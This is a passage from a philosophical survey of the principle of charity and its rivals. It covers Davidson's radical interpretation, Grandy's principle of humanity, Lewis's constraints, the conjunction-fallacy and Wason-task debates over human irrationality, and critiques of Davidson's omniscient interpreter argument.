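Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in the early 1990s that Davidson had not shown that charity is necessary. An interpreter with so little evidence may need it, but they saw no reason to think that anyone must be able to discover meanings from that evidence alone. Linguists who study an unfamiliar language know that its speakers are human and that human languages have a lot in common. Children may be born with expectations about language that make learning it possible. If so, nobody is ever in the radical interpreter's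 position.

Davidson answered that meaning is public, in the sense that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about what a speaker means. If he was right, the assumption of charity that every such interpreter must make also tells us something about what meaning is; otherwise, it may be only a useful method for people in an unusual situation. Quine relied on much the same premise about meaning when he excluded differences in how people's brains work, and Fodor and Lepore had no reason to grant it to either of them. Still, their linguist also makes an assumption about the speakers' beliefs, since she expects them to think much as other people do. Her assumption is closer to the principle of humanity than to charity. That principle is the rule that an interpreter should attribute the beliefs a person would intelligibly have in the speaker's position.

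McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objected that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional doubts about whether the external world or other minds exist could not arise. He thought this was absurd, because they plainly do arise. Davidson welcomed the consequence and had already defended it by imagining an omniscient interpreter. Eelink (2014), in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*, quotes Davidson's remark that anyone who accepts his account of communication "can tell the sceptic to get lost". McGinn's argument will therefore persuade only readers who are more confident that sceptical doubts make sense than that Davidson's account is right.

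If charity does determine what people mean, we can still ask how we know this and whether it could have been otherwise. Davidson thought charity was part of our concepts of belief and meaning, so we could know it without investigating anyone. In 2006 Kathrin Glüer pointed out that this fits badly with what he had learned from Quine, who rejected any sharp line between truths about concepts and truths about the world. She thought there were independent reasons to treat charity as an empirical truth. It might still be a necessary one, just as many philosophers think it is necessary that water is H₂O, although chemists had to discover it. But she concluded that our intuitions about what is possible support only the view that charity is a psychological law. If she is right, we can safely assume that charity applies to human beings, but there could be creatures with beliefs to whom it does not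 apply.

In a companion paper, Peter Pagin moved further from Davidson. He argued that nobody could justify charity if it were a basic principle that needed no evidence. He proposed treating meanings like the unobserved entities of a scientific theory and asking what best explains why people agree so widely about which sentences to accept. Suppose two people answer twenty yes-or-no questions about what is in front of them. If their answers were as unrelated as coin tosses, they would agree on all twenty about once in a million times. They might mean different things and also have different beliefs, with the differences happening to cancel out on each question, but it is simpler and more probable that their meanings and beliefs are the same. On Pagin's approach, charity is a conclusion from evidence that could have been different. However, because he relies on simplicity to reach that conclusion,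 his argument won't persuade anyone who agrees with Quine that simplicity is no guide to meaning.

### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson expected more than one theory to pass his procedure. For example, a function like the one that exchanged the rabbit, the owl and the stone would give the interpreter a second theory, on which "dor" and "mip" refer to different things than in the first theory but every sentence is true in the same circumstances. Davidson concluded that there is no fact about which theory gets the reference of "mip" right. He regarded reference as only a device for working out when sentences are true.

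Davidson compared this to measuring temperature. Suppose a pan of water warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius and then to 40. On the Fahrenheit scale, it goes from 50 to 68 and then to 104. The second rise is twice the first on both scales, so this ratio is a fact about the water. The first rise doubles the Celsius reading but not the Fahrenheit one, so it doesn't show that the water became twice as hot. In the same way, the pairing of "mip" with goats belongs to only one theory of the herdsman's language, but "Dor mip" is true in the same circumstances under both theories. Davidson identified meaning with this shared structure, so unlike Quine, he did not conclude that there are no facts about what people mean.

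The comparison with thermometers is less straightforward when theories differ about beliefs as well as reference. When the herdsman accepted "Dor mip" at dusk, he was wrong if "mip" means "goat" but right if it also applies to distant boulders at dusk. Two working thermometers never disagree in this way. Davidson replied that a sentence is true or false only as part of a particular language, and the two theories attribute different languages to the herdsman. The theories contradict each other only if someone treats the two languages as one.

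In this case the interpreter has good reasons to prefer the theory on which the speaker made a mistake. But Davidson allowed that, even with all the evidence, an interpreter could sometimes attribute either a different belief to a speaker or a different meaning to his words. If two such theories did equally well, Davidson would have to say that there is no fact about whether the speaker was mistaken.

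## Should an interpreter assume that speakers are right, or that they are like us?

In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), the philosopher Richard Grandy described a case in which an interpreter seems to go wrong by assuming that the speaker is right. Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." In front of him is a man holding a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man isn't a philosopher. The only man at the party who is drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, and Paul has never seen or heard of him.

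An interpreter who simply makes as many of Paul's beliefs true as possible should say that he has a true belief about the man in the garden. Almost anyone else would say he has a false belief about the man in front of him.

### A mistake that makes sense

Grandy was criticising Quine, who wanted translators to avoid making speakers deny obvious truths. Gibson (2010) explains in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity* that Grandy thought this was right but incomplete. Some truths are more obvious than others, and what is obvious to a person depends on what he is paying attention to, what he expects and his past experience. It is obvious to the man in the garden that he is drinking a martini, but Paul has no way of knowing it.

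Grandy instead proposed the principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should choose the interpretation that makes the connections among a speaker's beliefs, his desires and the world "as similar to our own as possible". He argued that we interpret people to explain and predict what they do, and that we usually make these predictions by imagining that we have their beliefs and desires. This method would fail for someone whose beliefs led to actions in a completely different way from ours, even if we had a full list of his beliefs.

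Anyone who saw a martini glass at a party would probably think it contained a martini, so Paul's mistake is easy to understand. A belief about the man in the garden would be much harder to explain. Grandy suggested that people generally have beliefs about a physical object only if it has affected them, perhaps through what someone else told them. The man in the garden has not affected Paul at all. Grandy concluded that it is better to attribute to Paul "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth".

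The example is slightly awkward, because Paul's sentence may be true even if the principle of humanity gives the right account of his belief. In 1966 Keith Donnellan used a similar case to argue that a speaker can refer to someone with a description that does not fit him. Saul Kripke later replied that we should distinguish the person a speaker has in mind from the person his words refer to. On Kripke's view, Paul has the man in front of him in mind, but his words refer to the man in the garden. Paul's two beliefs about the man in front of him are false, and they lead him to say something that is true by luck.

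Gibson's version of the case avoids this complication. Paul mishears people calling a man "Ron" and describing him as a philatelist, and says, "John is a philosopher." A philosopher called John happens to be in the garden. Paul has never heard of this man, so it would be odd to say that Paul's use of "John" refers to him, even though that interpretation would make the remark true.

Neither version is a problem for everyone who accepts charity. In *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language*, Fitzgerald (2008) argues that Grandy's criticisms work against Quine's principle but not against the one Davidson developed. Davidson allowed for understandable errors, and he thought an interpreter should accept disagreement about how things are more readily than about how they look. Paul is right about how the glass looks and wrong about what is in it, the sort of mistake Davidson expected people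 to make. Davidson later agreed with Lewis that an interpreter should "maximize the intelligibility of the speaker, not sameness of belief".

This brings Davidson close to Grandy, but Gibson thinks a difference remains. Davidson decided which mistakes were acceptable by asking how evidence supports belief, so his standard was how people ought to reason. Grandy's standard was how people actually think, which could include bad reasoning if it is common enough.

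### Lewis's six constraints

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis proposed six constraints that link the physical facts about a person to their beliefs, their desires and the meanings of their words. Lewis called this person Karl, but the constraints apply to Paul as well.

| Constraint | What it requires | How it applies to Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | He believes and wants what we would in his place | He thinks the man in front of him has a martini |
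| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | He crosses the room to meet someone he takes to be a philosopher |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to say only what is true in their language, and expect this of each other | He would not call the man a philosopher unless he believed it |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of his sentences | "Martini" follows the same rule here as in "She spilt her martini" |
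| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes | If someone asks what the man is drinking, he says "A martini" |
| Triangle | His beliefs are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours | If he spoke French, he would be as confident of "Il boit un martini" as of what we express by "He is drinking a martini" |

Lewis first considered a crude form of charity, on which Paul, the speaker being interpreted, should have the same beliefs and desires as we do wherever the other constraints allow it. He preferred a version that takes account of what has happened to Paul. It requires a single method of learning from experience that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Paul's evidence to roughly his. It also requires a single set of basic values that, combined with each person's beliefs, would produce roughly that person's desires.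 Lewis asked only for a rough match because upbringing can change the method and the values too. For example, some people learn to beware of hasty generalisations or to like raw eel, and others don't.

Although Lewis kept the name "charity", his version is very close to the principle of humanity. We know that the glass contains water and Paul doesn't, but the same method of learning could have produced both our belief and his. It could not easily have given Paul a belief about a man in the garden.

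Lewis hoped to state the rationalization principle using decision theory. At any given moment, Paul should choose an action with the highest expected utility. We find an action's expected utility by multiplying how much he wants each possible outcome by how likely he thinks it is, and adding up the results. Suppose meeting a philosopher is worth 10 to Paul and walking anywhere is worth −1. If he is 90 per cent sure that the man in front of him is a philosopher, crossing the room is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. If he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of meeting one in the garden, going there is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. So he crosses the room. If he had believed that the philosopher was in the garden, he would have gone outside.

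Grandy had rejected decision theory as a model of how we understand people, because nobody lists all of someone's beliefs and desires before predicting what he will do. Lewis was asking what makes an interpretation correct, so it didn't matter to him whether anyone could do the calculation. He saw decision theory as a tidy statement of things everyone already accepts about choice.

The principle of truthfulness connects beliefs to words through a social practice. In Lewis's example, "Ionlay!" is true when a lion is present. Karl wants to say it only when there is a lion, and he believes that the people he talks to want the same. When he hears it, he comes to believe that a lion is present, and he expects others to do the same. He also thinks they expect all this of him, or at least don't expect anything different. If enough people have attitudes like these, those attitudes give the sentence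 its meaning.

This also helps with Paul's remark. Lewis's interpreter, who works out beliefs before meanings, can first conclude that Paul has a false belief about the man in front of him. She then works out what "the man with a martini" means from the conventions Paul shares with other speakers, so she can say that his sentence is true without attributing to him a belief about the man in the garden.

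Lewis thought Davidson's method neglected truthfulness and made too little use of rationalization. As Lewis described it, Davidson's interpreter finds a speaker's beliefs and meanings using only charity, generativity and the triangle principle. What the speaker does when he isn't talking would help her work out his desires but would not limit which beliefs she could attribute to him.

According to Lewis, all six constraints come from common sense, and together they define what beliefs, desires and meanings are. A set of states counts as Karl's beliefs and desires only if it roughly fits the constraints. Lewis admitted that some might be redundant and that he might have missed others, and he later added a preference for interpretations that use more natural properties.

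### Knowledge and reasonableness

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson proposed that the correct interpretation of a speaker is the one that attributes the most knowledge to them, rather than the most true beliefs. If Paul had a belief about the man in the garden, it would be true, but Paul could not know it because nothing connects him with that man. On Williamson's principle, an interpreter gains nothing by attributing it to him.

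Paul doesn't know that the man in front of him is a philosopher either, because it is false. So if we look only at this belief, Paul knows the same amount on either interpretation. But suppose Paul adds, "He's holding his glass in his left hand." If "he" refers to the man in front of him, Paul knows this by looking. If it refers to the man in the garden, Paul can only be guessing. Once the interpreter considers more of what Paul says, she has a good reason to interpret him as talking about the man he can see.

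An interpreter gets less help from what people know when they know very little. Imagine that the whole party is staged, with actors reading from scripts and drinking coloured water. A newcomer who suspected nothing would know very little about the other guests, but we could still say what he believed about them. He would believe what was reasonable given what he saw and heard.

J. Robert G. Williams makes reasonableness central in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). His account has three layers. The first explains what perceptions and intentions represent in terms of their biological functions. In the second, the correct assignment of beliefs and desires is the one that makes the person most reasonable, given her experiences and actions. In the third, words get their meanings from conventions that connect them with these beliefs and desires.

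For Williams, being reasonable requires having beliefs that fit one's evidence, as well as beliefs and desires that fit together. Suppose we interpret a woman as believing that nothing exists beyond the small part of the world that she will ever deal with. This interpretation would be wrong even if her beliefs were consistent and everything she did made sense, because her experience gives her no reason to think that the world stops there. Similarly, Paul has good evidence that the man in front of him has a martini and none about a man he has never encountered. Williams would attribute the false belief to Paul because it is the reasonable one for him to have.

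### Using ourselves as the model

The principle of humanity requires a view about which beliefs make sense for a human being. Grandy thought we could get this view by using ourselves as the model. Using ourselves as the model does not by itself favour humanity over charity, since Jackman (2003) argues in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* that a version of Wilson's principle of charity is also compatible with the view that we understand other people by simulating them.

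Hans-Johann Glock objected that the principle of humanity is circular. To work out what she would believe in Paul's position, an interpreter must know what his position is, and that seems to include his other beliefs and desires. Gibson replies that the interpreter can compare complete interpretations instead. On one, Paul might have mistaken water for a martini, and on another, he might have a belief about somebody in the garden. She only needs to know where he is and what he can see and hear to judge which interpretation gives him the more human pattern of beliefs.

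She still has to know what a human pattern of beliefs looks like. If she finds out by imagining herself at the party, she relies on knowing her own beliefs. Grandy could allow this because he was only explaining how we translate people. But this reliance would be a serious problem for Davidson, who wanted to explain what it is to have beliefs at all. If Paul has beliefs only because they resemble his interpreter's, she needs beliefs of her own first, and on the same theory these would depend on another interpreter. John Heil raised a regress of this kind against Davidson's charity. Gibson thinks Davidson can avoid the regress by dropping the requirement that speakers agree with their interpreters, whereas simulation would bring it back.

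An interpreter could use a psychological theory instead of her imagination, but psychologists would have had to attribute beliefs to people to test it. Gibson sees one other possibility, that some of the typical connections among beliefs, desires and the world are part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire". Lewis held a view like this. On his account, the physical facts could also settle everyone's beliefs at once, because he wasn't describing steps that anyone had to carry out in order.

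An interpreter may also mistake the habits of her own culture for human nature. Suppose Paul comes from a town where hosts always serve water in martini glasses at the start of a party, and people jokingly call it "a martini". When Paul calls his drink a martini, an interpreter who imagines herself in his place will think he has mistaken water for gin, although he knows it is water.

Grandy can reply that Paul's position includes his upbringing, and Lewis explicitly includes upbringing in his version of charity. But an interpreter who grew up somewhere else can't learn about the joke just by imagining that she is Paul. She has to ask people from his town, which means interpreting them too. Charity has a similar problem, since an interpreter has to use her own beliefs to decide who is right. Lewis anticipated the complaint that such judgments are only our opinion, and asked whether it would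 be better to rely on an opinion we don't hold.

The principle of humanity is less useful for interpreting minds that are very different from ours. A guest from another planet might be able to smell alcohol and pay no attention to the shapes of glasses. We could allow for this by asking what we would believe if we had its sense of smell. But if it also learned from experience in a way that no human does, imagining ourselves in its place would no longer help.

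Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, makes a change that helps with unusual members of a familiar kind. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. Lewis says that the state still stores that number in a defective calculator, where it may have different effects. Similarly, the correct interpretation of Karl comes from the scheme that works best for his kind as a whole, even if another interpretation would fit him better in isolation. So Karl might want to be famous even though this desire never affects his behaviour in the usual way.

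This leaves open how we should interpret the first member of a new kind. Lewis thought that if Karl were unique, we would be right to consider him alone. He also accepted that it might be unclear which kind someone belongs to, and that that person's beliefs could then be indeterminate. Williams's account applies more easily to the visitor, because any creature with beliefs can be more or less reasonable. But an interpreter still has to use her own standards to decide what counts as a good reason.

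### A gambler who says that black is due

When a speaker looks at something in good light and describes it, all these principles usually support the same interpretation. His belief is true and reasonable, it counts as knowledge, and we would have believed the same. The principles can support different interpretations when a speaker has been unlucky, as Paul was, or when he may be reasoning badly.

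Suppose a roulette wheel has landed on red five times in a row and a gambler says, "Black is due." He might mean only that black hasn't come up for a while, which is true. Or he might think that black is now more likely than red, which is false if the wheel is fair. An interpreter who has only his words to go on, and who wants to maximise true belief or knowledge, will choose the first reading. An interpreter who follows Williams will choose it too, since it is reasonable to notice a run of reds. An interpreter who follows Grandy may well choose the second, because many people make this mistake and she might be tempted to make it herself.

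His bets could help settle the matter. If he would accept a smaller payout on black than on red, the harmless reading does not explain why. Unless he simply likes betting on black, he must think it is more likely to come up. Williams would then accept, as Davidson and Grandy would, that the gambler has made a mistake.

The disagreement matters more if people often reason badly, as many psychological experiments suggest. An interpreter who expects good reasoning has to treat each mistake as an exception that needs special evidence. An interpreter who follows Grandy can expect the common mistakes from the start, but only if she already knows which ones are common.

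## What happens to charity if people are systematically irrational?

Under Davidson's principle of coherence, an interpreter assumes that speakers mostly reason well. But since the 1960s psychologists have collected evidence that people often reason badly, and that different people make the same mistakes. Two of their experiments became standard examples in a dispute about whether charity is compatible with this evidence.

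### Linda and the four cards

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, a woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second.

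The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 are feminist bank tellers. In general:

*P(A and B) ≤ P(A)*

Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for a violation of this rule in a direct comparison. They thought people judged how well Linda fitted each description and gave the answer as a probability. When other students ranked a list of descriptions by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, their average ranking almost exactly matched the rankings by probability.

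Statistical training made little difference when the two statements were mixed in with six others. The conjunction was ranked above "bank teller" by 89 per cent of students with no background in statistics and 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science. Training helped when people rated the two statements directly, with an error rate of 82 per cent among undergraduates and 36 per cent among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

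Peter Wason's selection task, published in 1968, tests how people reason with the word "if". Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a D, another letter, a 3 and a 7. People are given the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. They then pick the cards they would turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four. They should pick the D and the 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule, but not the 3, because nothing on its back could break it.

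*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments that used abstract rules like this one, everyday rules, such as rules about journeys, or rules about what people may do, such as "if people are drinking beer, they must be over 19". With the beer rule, the task is to find people who might be breaking it. The table shows how often people made each of the four standard selections, as a percentage of the total for those four.

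| Kind of rule | Experiments | D only | D and 3 | D, 3 and 7 | D and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 104 | 36 | 39 | 5 | 19 |
| Everyday | 44 | 23 | 37 | 11 | 29 |
| Permission or duty | 80 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 64 |

The column headings use the cards from the abstract example. These figures overstate how well participants did, because they leave out everyone who made some other selection. In one experiment with 351 people, for which Ragni and colleagues list every selection, only about 6 per cent got the answer right.

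### Could an experiment show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show that people lack the basic ability to reason well. He was responding to Wason's task and to earlier work by Tversky and Kahneman. Cohen thought we could only find out which rules of reasoning are correct by testing proposed rules against ordinary people's intuitions about particular inferences, and then tidying up the result. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason has to start from the same intuitions and tidy them up in the same way. So, he concluded, the description of how people can reason will match the account of how they ought to.

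Cohen compared reasoning with grammar. English speakers often produce garbled sentences when they are tired or distracted, but no linguist would conclude that they have the wrong grammar for English. Similarly, he attributed apparent mistakes in reasoning experiments to illusions, a lack of education or experimenters who applied the wrong standard.

Stephen Stich replied to Cohen in 1985. He and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had already argued that some people still accept the gambler's fallacy after thinking it over. If careful reflection were enough to make a rule correct, these people would be correct to think black is more likely after a run of reds. Cohen could say that they haven't reflected enough, but he would then need a standard for "enough" that doesn't come from their own intuitions. The comparison with grammar is also weaker than it looks, because English speakers' usage determines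 what is grammatical in English, while gamblers' expectations don't affect how often a roulette wheel lands on black.

Thagard and Nisbett argued in 1983 that strong versions of charity would prevent psychologists from discovering bad reasoning. They suggested that an interpreter should call people irrational only when she has evidence for an account of how they are reasoning instead. The claim that people judge Linda by resemblance is such an account, and the matching rankings are evidence for it.

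In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stich went further. He thought we describe other people's beliefs by comparing them with our own, so we can't clearly identify the beliefs of anyone whose reasoning is too different from ours. This would limit what we can describe, but it would not show that everyone reasons well. A creature might have states very like beliefs and make terrible inferences with them, even though we couldn't express those states in our own words.

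Davidson accepted that people can be irrational. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), he adapted a case from Freud. A man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On his way home, he worries that it may now stick out and hurt someone. He decides that, all things considered, it isn't worth going back, but he goes back anyway. We can call this irrational only because nearly everything else about him makes sense. He knows what branches do, he doesn't want anyone to get hurt, and he thinks people should do what they judge best. Davidson explained such cases by dividing the mind into overlapping parts, so that a desire in one part can cause an action despite the person's overall judgment.

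In "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985), Davidson argued that a person is irrational when he departs from his own standards, and that nobody could have beliefs without following the basic standards most of the time. The Linda experiment fits this account quite well. Tversky and Kahneman found that untrained subjects generally accepted the conjunction rule when someone stated it in the abstract. They broke a rule they accepted, which is the kind of irrationality Davidson thought an interpreter could identify.

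Tversky and Kahneman, however, suspected that "incoherence is more than skin deep". They rejected the idea that people have a coherent set of beliefs which errors then distort. If they were right, there may be no exact probabilities behind a person's answers for an interpreter to find. Davidson needs only enough coherence to make the person's beliefs recognisable, but an account like Lewis's, which uses expected utility, needs degrees of belief that at least roughly obey the rules of probability.

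### What did the subjects think "probable" meant?

When people accepted "It is more probable that Linda is a feminist bank teller", the experimenters, like radical interpreters, had to decide whether those people had a false belief about probability or meant something else by the sentence.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that psychologists should "apply interpretive charity". They considered whether people took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. On that reading, most of the answers would be sensible. But 82 per cent of people still made the error when they rated each statement on a scale, a task that gave them less reason to read it that way. In a similar study, doctors judged which symptoms a patient probably had, and on average 91 per cent of the answers contained the same error. The researchers asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken a listed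 symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said no.

These checks don't show what people meant by "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the German word for "probability" to an imaginary foreigner without using it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical ones. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", and others included "conceivability".

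Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that the students were interpreting the question sensibly. People normally assume that what they are told is relevant, but the description of Linda is irrelevant to whether a conjunction can be more probable than one of its parts. So the students could reasonably take the question to be about something else, such as which statement is more plausible given her history. To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked some students how typical Linda was of each group before asking about probability. The first question gave the description a purpose, and the error rate on the second fell from 88 to 59 per cent.

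The sample of 18 is very small, and people who paraphrase a word badly may still use it correctly. Most people would struggle to define "because", for example. But the study is a reason to doubt that 85 per cent of people have a false belief about probability. A better test removes the word, as these versions do.

| Question | Who ran it | People | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which statement about Linda would you bet on, if you could win $10? | Tversky and Kahneman | 60 | 56% |
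| Which sequence of dice rolls would you bet on? (real money) | Tversky and Kahneman | 125 | 65% |
| What percentage of men have had a heart attack, and what percentage are over 55 and have had one? | Tversky and Kahneman | 147 | 65% |
| The same, as a number out of 100 men | Tversky and Kahneman | 117 | 25% |
| How many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers? | Hertwig and Gigerenzer | 20 and 23 | 0% and 13% |

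The last two rows suggest that most people can apply the conjunction rule when they count individuals, so the original Linda result doesn't show that they can't understand the rule.

But misreading "probable" doesn't easily explain the first three rows. In the dice problem, a die had four green faces and two red ones. People could win $25 if their chosen sequence came up, and most preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The shorter sequence is the longer one without its first green, so it appears every time the longer one does. Hertwig and Gigerenzer replied that people may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds, in any order. Two greens in six rolls are about twice as likely as one green in five (0.082 against 0.041), so on that reading most people chose correctly.

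The question about heart attacks is harder to explain away. "Percentage" is a mathematical word, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer's own subjects often used it to explain "frequency". The people who broke the rule also do not seem to have simply taken the second question to be about the percentage of men over 55 who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman put that question to another group, the average answer was 59 per cent, while those who had broken the rule had given an average of 45 per cent for the original question.

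Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated a joint experiment by Hertwig, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers with 1,032 people. Each person estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". The second phrase could mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" often does, but the average was still 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to read that way. The effect did not appear for a second character, James, who came from a Bohemian family. His averages were 18.4 for "Republicans" and 15.2 for "Republicans and artists".

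Nobody in this experiment answered both questions, so it does not show that any one person held inconsistent beliefs. It is also compatible with Hertwig and Gigerenzer's low error rates, because their subjects saw all the categories together and could compare them. Most likely, a good description does distort people's estimates, and many people correct the distortion when they notice that one group includes the other. Payment and discussion also reduce errors. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found fewer violations when people had a mild financial incentive.

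The answers to Wason's task are harder to rescue by reinterpreting a word. If people took "if" to work in both directions, so that every 3 must also have a D on its back, then any of the four cards could break the rule, and they should turn over all of them. Only 19 of the 351 people in the large experiment did. They may instead have understood the rule but answered a different question. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people choose cards as if they were investigating a general rule about things that are rare. Someone who wants to know whether a mushroom causes a rash would sensibly talk to people who ate it and people with rashes, but not to everyone with clear skin. On this view, people reason well but overlook the instruction that the rule is only about four cards.

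### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Whether people make the same mistakes matters more to an interpreter who relies on charity than how many mistakes they make. Suppose an interpreter wants to know whether the word "wex" means "probable" or "typical". She asks 100 speakers ten questions of the form "Which of these is more wex?" In eight of the questions, the more probable option is also the more typical. In the other two, which resemble the Linda problem, the less probable option is more typical.

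Suppose "wex" in fact means "probable", and 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. First imagine that the mistakes are scattered, so that 20 people get each question wrong. If the interpreter takes "wex" to mean "probable", she counts 800 answers as right. If she takes it to mean "typical", she counts 80 right answers on each of the eight questions where the two meanings agree and 20 on each of the other two, for a total of 640 + 40 = 680. She therefore correctly chooses "probable".

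Now imagine that all 200 mistakes are on the last two questions, where everyone chooses the more typical option.

| Interpretation of "wex" | Right answers if mistakes are scattered | Right answers if mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 800 | 800 |
| Typical | 680 | 1,000 |

The speakers are wrong as often as before, but an interpreter who tries to read them as right will now choose the wrong meaning. Adding more speakers would not help, because they all make the same mistake, so a larger group only makes the wrong interpretation look better supported. If their mistakes were independent, the majority of a larger group would be less likely to be wrong. For example, if each person has a 20 per cent chance of error, the majority of 3 people will be wrong about one time in ten, and the majority of 25 less than one time in a thousand.

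The eight easy questions don't help either, because both interpretations always fit the answers equally well. The interpreter's choice depends on the two questions that separate the meanings. She will still choose "probable" if fewer than half the answers to those two are wrong, but "typical" if more than half are, however sensible the speakers are otherwise. The Linda question, with its 85 per cent error rate, is of this kind.

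An interpreter who follows Grandy can do better if she already suspects that people confuse probability with typicality. She can then say that "wex" means "probable" and that the speakers share this bias. This also explains all 1,000 answers, but it leaves her with two interpretations that fit equally well, as with the friend who called a ketch a "yawl". A later theorem describes a similar problem in working out what biased agents want.

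To choose between these interpretations, she needs a different kind of evidence. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that a judgment is a fallacy if most people who make it would agree, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real error and should have known better. People who had only misunderstood the question would say they knew the right answer all along. When the researchers confronted 24 doctors with their mistakes, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. One student, after accepting the conjunction rule, said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." That remark fits either interpretation. Someone who changes his answer after a lesson on probability may have corrected a belief or learned what the teacher means by the word.

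Bets are more useful, because a speaker who thinks "wex" means "typical" has no reason to put money on whatever is more wex. In the experiments, 56 per cent still bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller, so some people probably made a mistake about her rather than just using a word differently.

So charity can allow for a great deal of scattered error, and even for a shared error if people avoid it in other situations. Speakers who get the Linda problem wrong usually get it right when they count how many women fit each description, or when they know only Linda's age and sex. An interpreter can use these cases to work out what the speakers mean by "probable", and then describe their mistake.

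She could not do this if the speakers followed typicality in everything they said and did. Suppose they always bet on the more typical option, counted feminist bank tellers as more numerous than bank tellers, and never changed their minds when given an argument. Davidson would say that nothing was left to make "wex" mean "probable", whereas Stich would allow that they might be reasoning badly in a way that we could not describe. But if they were surprised every time they lost such a bet, she would have some evidence that they had expected to win, and that "wex" was about probability.

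## Could most of what a community believes be false?

A whole community might misjudge a question like the one about Linda, but Davidson argued that it could not be wrong about nearly everything. He gave a short version of the argument in "The Method of Truth in Metaphysics" (1977) and a fuller one in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983).

The principle of charity does not by itself establish that most of a community's beliefs are true, because the interpreter's own standards may be as bad as the speakers'. In that case the interpreter and the speakers would agree with each other but be wrong.

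Davidson wanted to rule this out because he thought only another belief can count as a reason for a belief. We can't step outside our beliefs to compare them with the world, so we can only check how well they fit together. But false statements can fit together too, as they do in a good novel. If most of our beliefs are true, however, a belief that fits with most of the others is probably true.

In steps, the argument is:

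1. What a speaker believes and means is whatever a fully informed interpreter would find.
2. There could be an interpreter who knows everything about the speaker's surroundings and about what would lead him to accept each of his sentences.
3. To interpret him at all, she would have to find that he mostly agrees with her.
4. Everything she believes is true.
5. So most of what the speaker believes is true.

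The fourth step is true by definition, because Davidson stipulates that this interpreter is omniscient. Critics have attacked all the other premises and the inference from a possible interpreter to our actual beliefs.

### Does the interpreter have to exist?

In "Davidson's Theism?" (1985), Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected that the argument works only if an omniscient interpreter really exists. Edward's *Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism* (2026) sets out their objection and several replies.

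If an omniscient interpreter is merely possible, we can conclude only that she would find us mostly right if she existed and interpreted us, not that we are mostly right. In a shop with dishonest staff, the takings might be correct if an inspector stood beside the till, because the staff would then behave, but this doesn't show that today's takings are correct. Similarly, if there were an omniscient interpreter, people might have different beliefs, or different beliefs might be true.

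Anthony Brueckner replied in 1991 that the omniscient interpreter doesn't have to live in our world. She could exist in another possible world (another way things might have been) and know everything about ours without affecting it, like an inspector who watches a recording of a shop's till.

Steven Reynolds suggested in 1993 that for any world without an omniscient interpreter, there could be another that is almost identical but contains one. People would have the same beliefs in both worlds, and nearly all the same facts would hold. So if their beliefs are mostly true in the world with the interpreter, they are mostly true in the world without one.

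Kirk Ludwig's 1992 objection is harder to answer. As Edward explains it, a sceptic can accept that interpretation requires agreement and then deny that there could be an omniscient interpreter. If most of our beliefs are false, someone who knew all the facts could not find that we mostly agreed with her, so by Davidson's own rule she could not interpret us. A sceptic who thinks we may be mostly wrong therefore has no reason to grant that she could. Davidson said there was nothing absurd in the idea of an omniscient interpreter, but his argument requires that she could interpret us in particular.

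Crane and Svoboda, in *Causation, interpretation and omniscience*, question whether Davidson can consistently describe an omniscient interpreter, because an omniscient being would already know what we believe and would have nothing to interpret. They therefore suppose that she knows only the "hard" facts about people's bodies and surroundings, and works out the "soft" facts about beliefs and meanings.

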